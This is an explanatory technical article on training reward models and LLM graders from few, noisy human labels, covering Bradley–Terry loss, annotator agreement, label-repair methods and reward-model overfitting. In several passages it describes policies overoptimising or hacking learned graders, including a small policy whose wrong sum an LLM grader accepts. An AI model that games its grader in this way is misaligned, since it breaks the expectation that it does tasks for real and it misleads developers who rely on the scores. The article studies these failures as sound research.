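# Overfitting and flexibility in reward models and LLM graders trained on few, noisy human labels

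## How a learned grader is trained and used

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In the first, they adjust the parameters of a neural network (the numbers, often billions, that determine its output) until it predicts the next word of ordinary text well. In the second, the model writes answers, each answer receives a score, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the scores are derived from human judgements, the second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

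People cannot score every answer produced in training. A single training run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a small experiment on training against automatic judges, required 76,800 scored answers (300 steps of 32 prompts, with eight answers per prompt). For the whole of *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used thousands of hours of paid labour to collect about 65,000 human comparisons. Developers therefore pay for a limited number of human judgements and use them to build an automatic scorer, which does most of the scoring.

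The *policy* is the model being trained, and a *grader* is any automated system that scores its answers. Most graders are either reward models or LLM graders. A *reward model* is a network trained on human comparisons of answers to give each answer a single numerical score. An *LLM grader* is a language model that scores or compares answers by writing a verdict.

### From one human choice to a score

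Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, a 20-year-old man wants tips for a first date the next day, a bicycle ride to the beach. Summary A mentions the first date, the cycling and his nerves, asks for advice, and ends with thanks. Summary B mentions the beach and a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring and what to do. A labeller reads the post and both summaries and picks one, say A.

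That choice is one bit of information and doesn't include a reason. A is three words longer than B, mentions the bicycles, and says thank you. Any of these would explain the choice, and so would an accidental click.

To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a person choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

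P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to one. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), this approach assumes that a human reward function exists and governs people's feedback, and that a machine learning model can approximate it.

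Training then adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable. It minimises the log loss, −log P(the choice made), averaged over all comparisons. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 0.69. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37, if the labeller chose A, and −log 0.31, or 1.17, if she chose B.

The size of the correction also differs. The push on the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the option the labeller did not choose, which is 0.31 if she picks A and 0.69 if she picks B. The surprising label therefore pushes more than twice as hard as the expected one. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a surprising label that is informative from one that is wrong, which is why label noise (differences between the recorded labels and the preferences they are meant to record) matters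 so much here.

Only differences between scores affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. Because each summary has a single score, the model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If summary A scores 0.8 higher than B, and B scores 0.8 higher than C, the model predicts that people will choose A over C 83% of the time. Single scores can't represent circular preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

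### The two types of grader

A reward model starts as an ordinary language model, whose last layer turns the network's internal representation of a text into a probability for each possible next word. The builder replaces that layer with one that outputs a single number, then trains the network on the comparisons with the loss above. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, always using a policy of the same size as the reward model.

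OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), extended the method from summaries to general instructions. Labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, about a thirtieth as many as the largest policy, which had 175 billion. OpenAI chose the smaller reward model to save computation and because training a 175-billion-parameter one had proved unstable, not because of overfitting to the labels.

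An LLM grader keeps its last layer and answers in words. Its input contains the post, the summary and an instruction, which may be just a question about whether the summary is good. Builders can simply prompt an existing model or fine-tune it on human verdicts. They can have the model write out its reasoning first or ask for the verdict immediately, in which case the probability of the word "yes" can serve as the score. They can also supply a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. For the beach post, a rubric might require the summary to mention the first date, include the request for tips, and add nothing that isn't in the post. *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which trained policies on medical questions with rubrics, needed one LLM grader both to check answers against single criteria and to give an overall preference.

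Fitting is less visible in an LLM grader than in a reward model, because it can happen without training any parameters. Someone who tries twenty wordings of a prompt and keeps the one that agrees best with fifty human labels has fitted the prompt to those labels.

### Selecting and training with the score

The simpler use of a score is *best-of-n* selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n summaries of the beach post, the grader scores each one, and the user gets the summary with the highest score.

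Selection still moves the output away from what the policy would have written on its own. A standard measure of this shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the log of how much more probable an output has become than it was under the starting model, averaged over the new outputs. For best-of-n, it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to put their experiments on a common axis. The divergence is about 1.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the best of 16, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000, and about 10 for the best of 60,000, the most they tried.

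Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. For each post, the policy writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Both OpenAI papers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). No human looks at these summaries during the run, and the 31,000 prompts that OpenAI set aside for this stage of InstructGPT carried no human labels. The labeller's opinion of the beach post therefore affects the policy only through the scores that the reward model gives to summaries of other people's posts.

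Training a policy against a learned grader works. Human judges preferred summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Most such training subtracts a *KL penalty* from the score. In Stiennon and colleagues' version the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

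for a summary y of a post x, where π is the current policy, π₀ the model it started from, and β a weight that the developer picks. If the reward model gives a summary 1.2, the policy has become 20 times as likely to write it as at the start, and β is 0.1, then the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, about 0.3, and the policy collects 0.9. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the term. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing. It also holds the summaries close to the kind that the reward model saw in training, where its scores deserve the most trust. The limit on how far a policy may move is its *KL budget*.

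Not every training run includes a KL penalty. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained question-answering models against LLM graders with a penalty of weight 0.2, while the runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* had none. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar improvement, so KL figures from the two methods are not comparable.

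### Proxy scores and gold scores

The score that the policy is trained on is the *proxy score*. Experimenters check whether the policy has really improved with a *gold score*, which comes from a more trusted source and is used only for this check. *Overoptimisation* occurs when the proxy score keeps rising during training while the gold score stalls or falls. *Over Optimization*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples by the same measure it was trained on. An overoptimised policy does improve by its training measure, but that measure is faulty. Overfitting a learned grader to its labels can lead to overoptimisation, because the policy is then trained on a faulty measure.

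The natural gold score is a fresh round of human judgements, and Stiennon and colleagues collected some. But the effects are often small, and tracing a curve takes many measurements, each with enough labels to estimate a preference rate accurately. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human with the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated its scores as the truth and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They could then compute the gold score of any policy at any point.

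Gao and colleagues, who ran the best-known experiment on overoptimisation, name two weaknesses of using a gold model in place of human labellers. First, the experiment cannot reveal a gap between what labellers pick and what people actually want, because the gold model is right by definition. Second, reward models tend to resemble one another. The gold and proxy models came from the same family of pretrained networks, so an answer that fools the proxy may fool the gold model too, which would make the measured damage too small. A third weakness matters more for anyone worried about noisy labels. The gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as better, so its labels were far cleaner than any human team produces. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed with one another on 73% of pairs.

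More recent work uses other stand-ins. On mathematics problems, the known answer can serve as the gold score. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a small policy added 5, 8 and 28 and wrote 31, and a 7-billion-parameter LLM grader accepted the answer. Comparing it with the known answer, 41, reveals the error. Where there is no known answer, experimenters use stronger models. *Eat Your Precision* chose among five candidate graders by how well each one's verdicts on 40 answers correlated with the majority verdict of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

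A majority vote only helps against errors that the graders do not share. Yue and Vance studied four smaller graders from four laboratories. When one grader rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Frontier models may do better, but using graders from different laboratories does not guarantee that their errors will differ.

### Three meanings of "flexible"

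A grader that can fit chance patterns in its labels is too flexible. "Flexible" has at least three meanings here, and in practice a grader can be flexible in one sense but not in another.

*Capacity* is the range of scoring functions a grader could fit, given its size and which of its parameters the builder trains. *Complexity of the learned function* is how complicated the trained grader's scoring rule is, regardless of the network's size. *Latitude* is how much remains open when the grader scores an answer. It ranges from none, for a program that checks for an exact match, to a great deal, for a language model that gives an open-ended verdict.

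A grader with a large capacity can still learn something simple. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, it did so only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators. The model had partly learned to favour longer summaries, a rule that requires only counting words. But it also scored the original summary above a copy with the people's roles swapped 97.2% of the time, which it could not have done by length alone.

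A grader can also compute a complex rule when only a few of its weights are trained. In one comparison, Yue and Vance froze a language model of 7 or 8 billion parameters and trained only a linear probe, a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's internal state, to predict which questions the model should decline to answer. They used 750 labelled questions to fit a few thousand weights, a tiny fraction of the number in the full network. The rule that turns a question into a score is still complex, because the text passes through the entire frozen network before the probe scores it. The probe's weights also outnumber the labels, so without some further restraint it could fit every label, including the wrong ones.

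A grader's latitude can change without any change to the network. Yue and Vance used the same 9-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-9B, as a grader in two ways. In one, it was given the question, the policy's answer and the correct answer, and had little to do beyond comparing the two answers. In the other, it was not given the correct answer and had to estimate the probability that the policy was right. A plain string match against the answer key, which they also ran, has no latitude. Showing a grader the correct answer also gives it knowledge it may have lacked, so the comparison doesn't test latitude alone.

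A grader could therefore be simpler than the policy it scores in at least three senses. It could have fewer trainable parameters, learn a simpler rule, or have less left to decide when it scores an answer. Whether it should be simpler is a separate question in each sense, and the answers could differ or all be no. Many people expect a yes because recognising a good answer looks easier than producing one, a difference called the generation–verification gap.

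## What scarce and noisy human labels do to the training signal

How flexible a grader can safely be depends on how many labels it is trained on, how many of them are wrong, and whether the wrong ones follow a pattern. Misleading labels come from near-ties, careless errors, real disagreements and biases that most people share, and collecting more labels helps with only some of these problems.

### Where the noise comes from

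Many comparisons are close to ties. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) gives an example from Anthropic's dialogue data in which someone wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. One reply asks what kind of running interests them, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. A labeller has little reason to prefer either reply, so a forced choice between them is close to random.

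The clearest measurement of label noise comes from asking the same people twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared replies to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few cases, 59% is hard to distinguish from chance. Ten people is a very small sample, but differences between people can't explain the inconsistency, because each person's choices were compared only with their own earlier ones.

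Some labels are wrong because the labeller was careless. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to reschedule something for 10 AM and a reply that changes the time to 2 PM. A labeller who prefers that reply has probably misread it or clicked the wrong button, and a second labeller is unlikely to make the same mistake.

Some disagreement between annotators remains however carefully they read. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, one model wrote 356 words of considerations and another wrote 53 words saying that it depends, and annotators could reasonably prefer either. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of pairs in one dataset, MultiPref, and 24% in another, HelpSteer2. When they read samples of these pairs to identify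 causes, they found that verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while factual or other errors in the replies played a part in only 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not annotator mistakes. That is probably right for the pairs they studied, but they had already removed pairs on which everyone's preference was slight, so the samples contain few near-ties. They also agreed only moderately with each other about the causes.

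If most labellers share a bias, such as favouring long or confident answers regardless of quality, their labels will agree and the dataset will look cleaner than it is. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, separates random from systematic variation because only systematic variation has structure that a model can learn. A shared bias is systematic, so a grader trained on these labels will learn it.

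If each labeller errs independently 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 10% of the time, and a vote of five 6%. With enough labels, near-ties also come out right, because the votes split about evenly, as they should. When people really do disagree 60–40, more labels give a better estimate of the 60%, but a single score can represent this only as a small lead, just as it would if every individual were slightly unsure. More votes also make errors from a shared bias more likely. If 60% of people pick a worse answer because it is longer, a vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a vote of 25 is wrong 85% of the time.

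### How often annotators agree

Agreement on labels in the early datasets was modest. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among InstructGPT's labellers. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other 73% of the time when judging summaries.

These percentages translate roughly into error rates. If two labellers each have an independent probability e of recording the wrong answer, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An e of 0.25 gives 62.5%, close to Anthropic's figure, and an e of 0.16 gives about 73%. The people who agreed with themselves 68% of the time would have an e of 0.20. The conversion counts every difference of taste as an error and every shared bias as a correct answer, so its estimate can be too high or too low.

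Later datasets often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The quadratic-weighted version penalises large differences on a rating scale more than small ones. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports this version for helpfulness ratings, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports it for direct comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, includes a small check of human agreement.

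| Data | Task | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (Zhang and colleagues) | Choose between two replies | 10,000 pairs, 4 annotators each | kappa 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, all annotations (Zhang and colleagues) | Rate the helpfulness of two replies | 12,000 pairs, 3–5 annotators each | kappa 0.389 |
| *HelpSteer2* as released | Rate helpfulness | 21,362 replies, the 3 closest ratings kept | kappa 0.706 (0.465 at first) |
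| HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues), 2025 | Compare replies on general, science, code and multilingual requests | 40,476 pairs, the 3 closest of 3–5 labels kept | kappa 0.890 |
| *TaP*, 2025 | Compare two replies | 300 samples | nearly 80% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Repeat one's own judgement after three days | 75 pairs | 68% |

Much of the table's apparent improvement in annotators, from poor to excellent within a few years, comes from filtering. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA collected three to five labels per pair, kept the three that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. If five people chose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three would always match, so keeping the best three would turn pure noise into perfect agreement. The effect is weaker on NVIDIA's six-point scale, and NVIDIA also recruited specialists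 and removed weak annotators. But the kappa of 0.890 was measured on the labels that survived filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often two people would agree on a fresh pair.

Automatic estimates of noise vary even more. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, on five datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which comes from online forums. If 48% of two-way labels were wrong at random, there would be almost nothing left to learn, so these figures can't be ordinary error rates.

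### What random flips cost

In the simplest model of noise, every label has the same probability e of being wrong. Three results follow, and e = 0.25 is a reasonable pessimistic value to use in them.

Noisy test labels make a good grader look mediocre. If a grader picks the truly better answer with probability a, it matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

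a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a grader's true accuracy is a = 0.90 and the label error rate is e = 0.25, its measured accuracy is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. A perfect grader would score 0.75. Label errors also shrink the differences between graders. A grader with a true accuracy of 0.80 would score 0.65, so a ten-point gap in true accuracy becomes a five-point gap in measured accuracy.

Noise also raises the number of labels needed. The signal in a label is the chance that it is right minus the chance that it is wrong, or 1 − 2e. The random scatter in an average of n labels falls with the square root of n. Keeping the ratio of signal to scatter constant therefore takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without noise: 1.6 times at e = 0.1, four times at e = 0.25 and 25 times at e = 0.4. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons with no flipped labels before they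 learned much. By this estimate, they would need about 8,000 at e = 0.25.

The last result concerns the margin, the lead that a grader gives to the better answer. With clean labels, the log loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so there is no best value. With flips, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals 1 − e, which happens at a margin of

ln((1 − e)/e)

or about 1.1 for e = 0.25. The average loss at that point is 0.56. A grader whose training loss falls well below 0.56 on such labels must be predicting some of the flips themselves, and it can only do that by fitting accidents.

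As long as the flip rate e is below one half, the better answer still has the higher best-fitting score, so uniform flips do limited harm when there is enough data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels and tested them on clean ones. Average accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were random (an e of about 0.25 for a two-way choice). It fell to 53.2%, about chance, when all of them were random.

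If e is known, a correction exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the algebra also holds for a reward model:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss(label as recorded) − e × loss(label reversed)] / (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.25, this is 1.5 times the ordinary loss minus 0.5 times the loss for the opposite label. Averaged over the flips, it equals the loss on clean labels. But on any single label it falls without limit as the margin grows, because the subtracted term keeps growing. This pushes a flexible grader with few labels even harder to fit each one. The *Guide* says that values of e from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation, which looks optimistic next to Anthropic's 63%.

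### When noise depends on the example

Real labellers make more errors on some pairs than on others. Almost everyone notices a wrong appointment time, but people disagree about whether someone in distress needs practical advice or sympathy. When e varies from pair to pair, each of the results above can fail.

When the label error rate e varies between pairs, their margins are no longer comparable. The best-fitting margin is 2.9 for a pair with e = 0.05 and 0.4 for a pair with e = 0.4, even if the better answer is better by the same amount in both. The score then partly measures how easy the difference is to see, so a policy trained on it gets more reward for improving what labellers can check easily. For some kinds of pair, such as a polished wrong answer against a plain correct one, e can exceed one half. The grader then learns to prefer the worse answer, and training on more labels of the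 same kind reinforces the error.

The formula for test accuracy also assumes that the grader's mistakes are unrelated to the labellers'. If a grader is wrong on 10% of pairs, and the test labels are wrong on the same 10% because the grader and the labellers both favoured longer answers, the measured accuracy is 100%.

In their CleanRM experiments, Pan and colleagues tested how much worse a grader does when its correction assumes the same flip rate for every answer. They took three datasets of rated answers, treated the ratings as true, and flipped labels at rates that depended on the answer, keeping 5% of the training labels clean. Their method trains a small network to estimate flip rates for each answer, so that the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar answers. On HelpSteer, a grader with no correction had an R² of −0.187, worse than predicting the average every time. Correcting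 with a single global rate raised it to 0.100, and correcting with individual rates raised it to 0.343. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, the three figures were 0.652, 0.689 and 0.803.

The noise was artificial, and the "clean" labels were ordinary ratings, so these gains probably overstate how well the method works. The comparison still matters because the usual robustness test is easier. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) calls it a standard protocol to swap the labels of a fixed share of pairs chosen uniformly at random. A grader that passes this test has been shown to tolerate the kind of noise that more data would have removed anyway. Pan and colleagues point out that individual flip rates generally can't be estimated from noisy labels alone, so they need the clean 5%.

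### Repairing the labels

Some methods try to find the bad labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order. They defined a pair's *preference strength* as the score of the chosen reply minus the score of the rejected one, averaged over the ten models. The strength was negative for about 25% of pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected reply higher even after training on the label.

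To check the strength measure, the researchers sorted a validation set by it and had GPT-4 label the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, models trained on the next two did about as well as guessing, and the other six tenths were useful for training. Reversing the labels in the weakest tenths made them useful too.

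The full method reverses the doubtful labels before training. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, policies trained against the ordinary grader drifted abruptly late in the run, while those trained against the repaired graders drifted steadily. GPT-4 judged the latter policies clearly better on harmful requests but only somewhat better on ordinary ones.

This may have removed minority views as well as errors. The 16.4% agreement with GPT-4 suggests that many labels were wrong, but GPT-4 is only one more judge and may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward models. If a labeller prefers short answers and most others prefer long ones, her labels would also get negative strengths. Reversing them goes further than ignoring them, because it counts them as votes for the answers she rejected. With only one label per pair, we can't distinguish her from a careless labeller.

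Leaving out a doubtful label is a milder correction than reversing it. In their optimal-transport paper, Pan and colleagues match each label to the grader's predictions for similar texts and leave out the share of the data that matches worst. With the artificial noise used in the CleanRM experiments, this raised R² on HelpSteer from −0.187 to 0.286 without any clean labels. But the method discards labels that contradict the consensus among similar examples, whether they are errors or the judgments of a consistent minority.

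*Label smoothing* changes how confident the grader becomes and leaves every label in place. It replaces the target probability of 1 for the chosen answer with 1 − α, so the loss becomes

−(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of the recorded choice. This is the same loss that random flips at rate α would produce on average, so it caps the best-fitting margin at ln((1 − α)/α), about 2.2 for α = 0.1. Smoothing thus adds the reversed-label loss that the correction for known flips subtracts. The correction removes a bias and increases variance, while smoothing does the reverse, and with few labels variance is usually the bigger problem.

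Wang, Zheng and colleagues found smoothing most useful on the tenth of the data with the strongest preferences, where one might least expect it to help. Without it, the training loss on those pairs fell quickly to zero while the validation loss rose, which they attribute to the grader learning surface patterns. Smoothing reduces the influence of all labels, including errors and minority views, without removing any.

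An *adaptive margin* uses preference strength to spread scores out. The loss for a pair becomes −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), where m is the estimated strength, so a clearly preferred response must outscore the other by more before the loss becomes small. This improved accuracy on almost all of the data, but used alone it did not remove the label noise. Accuracy on the original validation labels peaked at around 4,500 steps and then declined, as it did for the ordinary grader, and results on validation labels from GPT-4 fluctuated. The repaired graders were steadier but scored lower on the original labels, so a developer with only those labels would have picked the wrong grader.

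Repeat annotation is the only method that can distinguish an annotator's mistake from a real disagreement, provided the extra labels are kept for training. A majority vote discards most of that information. Zhang and colleagues trained a grader on majority labels from HelpSteer2 and measured the difference between the scores it gave two replies. The difference averaged 1.57 points where annotators agreed, and 1.34 where some strongly preferred one reply and others strongly preferred the other. A policy trained with this grader would therefore receive almost as much reward for satisfying one group of annotators as for satisfying all of them.

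The alternative is a *soft label*, the fraction of annotators who chose each answer, which preserves the minority's share. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses soft labels as its training data. They are still uncommon in practice, and *ResponseRank* (2025) randomly drew one of MultiPref's four labels for each pair to imitate how developers normally collect data.

A grader can also predict a variance along with each score. Zhang and colleagues found that graders of this kind were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale (AUROC) where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A common version treats an answer's value as a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s, so that

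P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, show that comparisons alone can't determine these numbers. Doubling every r and every s leaves every probability unchanged.

To remedy this, they add two coarse labels for each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.50, then only r = 1 and s = 1 fit. With 8,000 MultiPref pairs, an ordinary reward model trained on soft labels scored 71.7% on RewardBench. A variance model scored 73.2% without the extra labels and between 78.4% and 82.1% with them.

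Those extra labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek LLM graders, and the ordinary reward model was trained without them. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger grader's labels and have little to do with variance. On another benchmark, PPE-P, the ordinary model scored 59.3% and a version trained with DeepSeek labels scored 58.2%.

Still, the variance was useful for choosing answers. Fang and colleagues got better best-of-n results by scoring each answer at a low quantile (its mean minus a multiple of s). This rule lowers the scores of answers whose value is uncertain, including those that some people love and others dislike. The variance therefore reflects minority views, and the developer's choice of quantile determines whether they affect the score.

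### Many cheap labels or few careful ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy quick labels from crowd workers or fewer, more careful labels from experts. If errors are random flips, the arithmetic above implies that a label's value is roughly proportional to (1 − 2e)², where e is the error rate. This factor is 0.25 for a crowd label with e = 0.25 and 0.64 for an expert label with e = 0.10, so the expert label is worth buying if it costs less than about 2.6 times as much.

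By the same rule, it is better for three cheap labellers to label different pairs than for all three to label every pair. Their majority vote on one pair is wrong 16% of the time and is worth about 0.47, while three labels on three different pairs are worth 0.75 in total. Some repeats are still useful, because without them the developer can't measure e or find the pairs on which people disagree.

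*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which the policy trains directly on noisy rewards. If the noise averages zero and is independent each time, it adds variance to the policy update but leaves its expected direction correct. Let σ²(c) be the noise variance when the developer spends c on each attempt. A fixed budget buys fewer attempts as c rises, so the bound on the added variance is smallest where c × σ²(c) is smallest.

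The answer then depends on how much the label variance falls as the price rises. If doubling the price more than halves the variance, the developer should buy the best labels available, and if it less than halves it, the cheapest. Cheap labels are also better if part of the noise can't be removed at any price. If noise falls linearly to zero at some maximum price, the cheapest and most expensive labels are both better than anything in between. Averaging the labels of independent annotators halves the variance each time the price doubles, so by this measure it makes no difference, but the policy's own randomness then makes cheap labels on more attempts the better choice.

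All of this depends on the noise having zero mean. Timor and colleagues also prove that if the rewards contain a systematic bias, the squared error of the estimated update consists of a variance that shrinks with more attempts and a bias term that does not. If labellers favour long answers, collecting more of the same labels only gives a more precise estimate of that preference.

Label noise is harder to average out when a policy is trained on a learned grader's scores. The flips in the grader's training labels may have zero mean, but the grader is trained once, and any noise it fits stays fixed afterwards. Each time the policy produces an answer of the affected kind, it receives the same wrong score. Noise that was random across labels has become a bias in the policy's training signal, and scoring more answers can't average it out. The noise has to be averaged out earlier, while the grader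 is learning, by using more labels or restricting what the grader can fit.

To address biases in the labels themselves, the developer needs some judgements that don't share the bias, and a small number can help a lot if they are used to correct the cheap labels. CleanRM's clean 5% worked this way. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar result with an LLM as the cheap labeller. Guided by human judgements and shown similar verified examples, the LLM matched a set of human-verified labels more often than either an unguided LLM or human annotators working alone. The LLM annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, but they may still need such correction because LLM graders can share errors, as Yue and Vance found.

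## How a reward model overfits

A wrong label does lasting damage only if the reward model fits it. The log loss encourages this because the loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin d, the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, grows. Once the model scores the chosen answer higher in every training pair, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. The gradient with respect to d has size 1/(1 + e^d), which shrinks quickly as d grows but never reaches zero, so the margins keep growing, ever more slowly, for as long as training continues.

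This happens only when the network can satisfy all the labels at once. A flexible enough network can do so, even when some labels are wrong, unless the labels contradict each other, as when the same pair gets opposite verdicts or the preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A). Training sets usually have one label per pair, and many answers appear in only one pair, so there are few chances for contradiction.

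Wrong labels gain influence as training goes on. Suppose the model has learned the general pattern, so that correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 3 and mislabelled pairs a margin of −3. Each correctly labelled pair then pushes the model with a strength of 0.05, and each mislabelled pair with a strength of 0.95, so one wrong label has about as much influence as 20 correct ones. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, their combined push is more than six times that of the rest.

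*Reason to Rote* (2025) observed this order of events in language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. For example, the training data gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143 instead of 5485. By about step 4,000, the models answered such sums correctly, although they had never seen the right answers to them. They learned the wrong answers only later, and still solved new sums almost perfectly. Human preferences don't follow an exact rule as addition does, so the two stages may be less distinct in a reward model.

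### An answer compared only once

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) reduces the problem to three answers, each with its own adjustable score and no network connecting them. The true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. They choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, so the first answer wins each comparison with probability 0.73.

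In the thousand comparisons, the first answer wins about 731 times, so the best-fitting gap is ln(731/269), or 1.0, which is correct. The first and third answers are compared only once, so the best-fitting gap between them is infinite, in favor of whichever wins. The third answer wins with probability 0.27. The reward model then ranks a worthless answer above the best one because of a single label, and a policy with no KL limit will always choose it.

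More data doesn't necessarily prevent overfitting. Zhu and colleagues prove that for any number of comparisons above 500, there is a problem with three answers in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fitted scores have an arbitrarily large loss on new comparisons. Comparing each answer many times protects against this, but in language data almost every answer is rarely compared, like the third answer in their problem. Real reward models do much better than this example because a network shares parameters between answers, so labels on other answers also affect an answer's score.

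Training stops before any score becomes infinite, but even a moderate gap between scores can distort the policy. A gap of 5 leaves a loss of only 0.007. The policy that maximises the score r minus a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. With β = 1, a gap of 5 multiplies an answer's relative weight by about 148. If the starting policy wrote an overrated answer once in 1,000 attempts and every other answer scores 5 lower, the trained policy writes it 13% of the time. Widening the gap to 10 lowers the loss by less than 0.007 but raises that share to 96%.

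A larger β would cancel the growth in reward gaps if they all grew by the same factor, but it doesn't correct a gap that has the wrong sign or is too large relative to the others. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes preference probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley–Terry models, and adds a penalty that gives the loss a finite minimum.

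### Why one pass is the usual limit

When OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model, additional passes through the training data (*epochs*) quickly worsened the loss on held-out comparisons, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference.

OpenAI's use of rankings initially made the problem worse. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs. These pairs contain less information than 36 separate labels, because nine answers have only 362,880 possible orders and a complete ranking therefore carries at most about 18 bits. At first, OpenAI shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, so a single pass could update the model on the same answer eight times, and the model overfitted within that pass. OpenAI solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The network then had to process each answer only once,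 and accuracy and log loss on held-out data improved.

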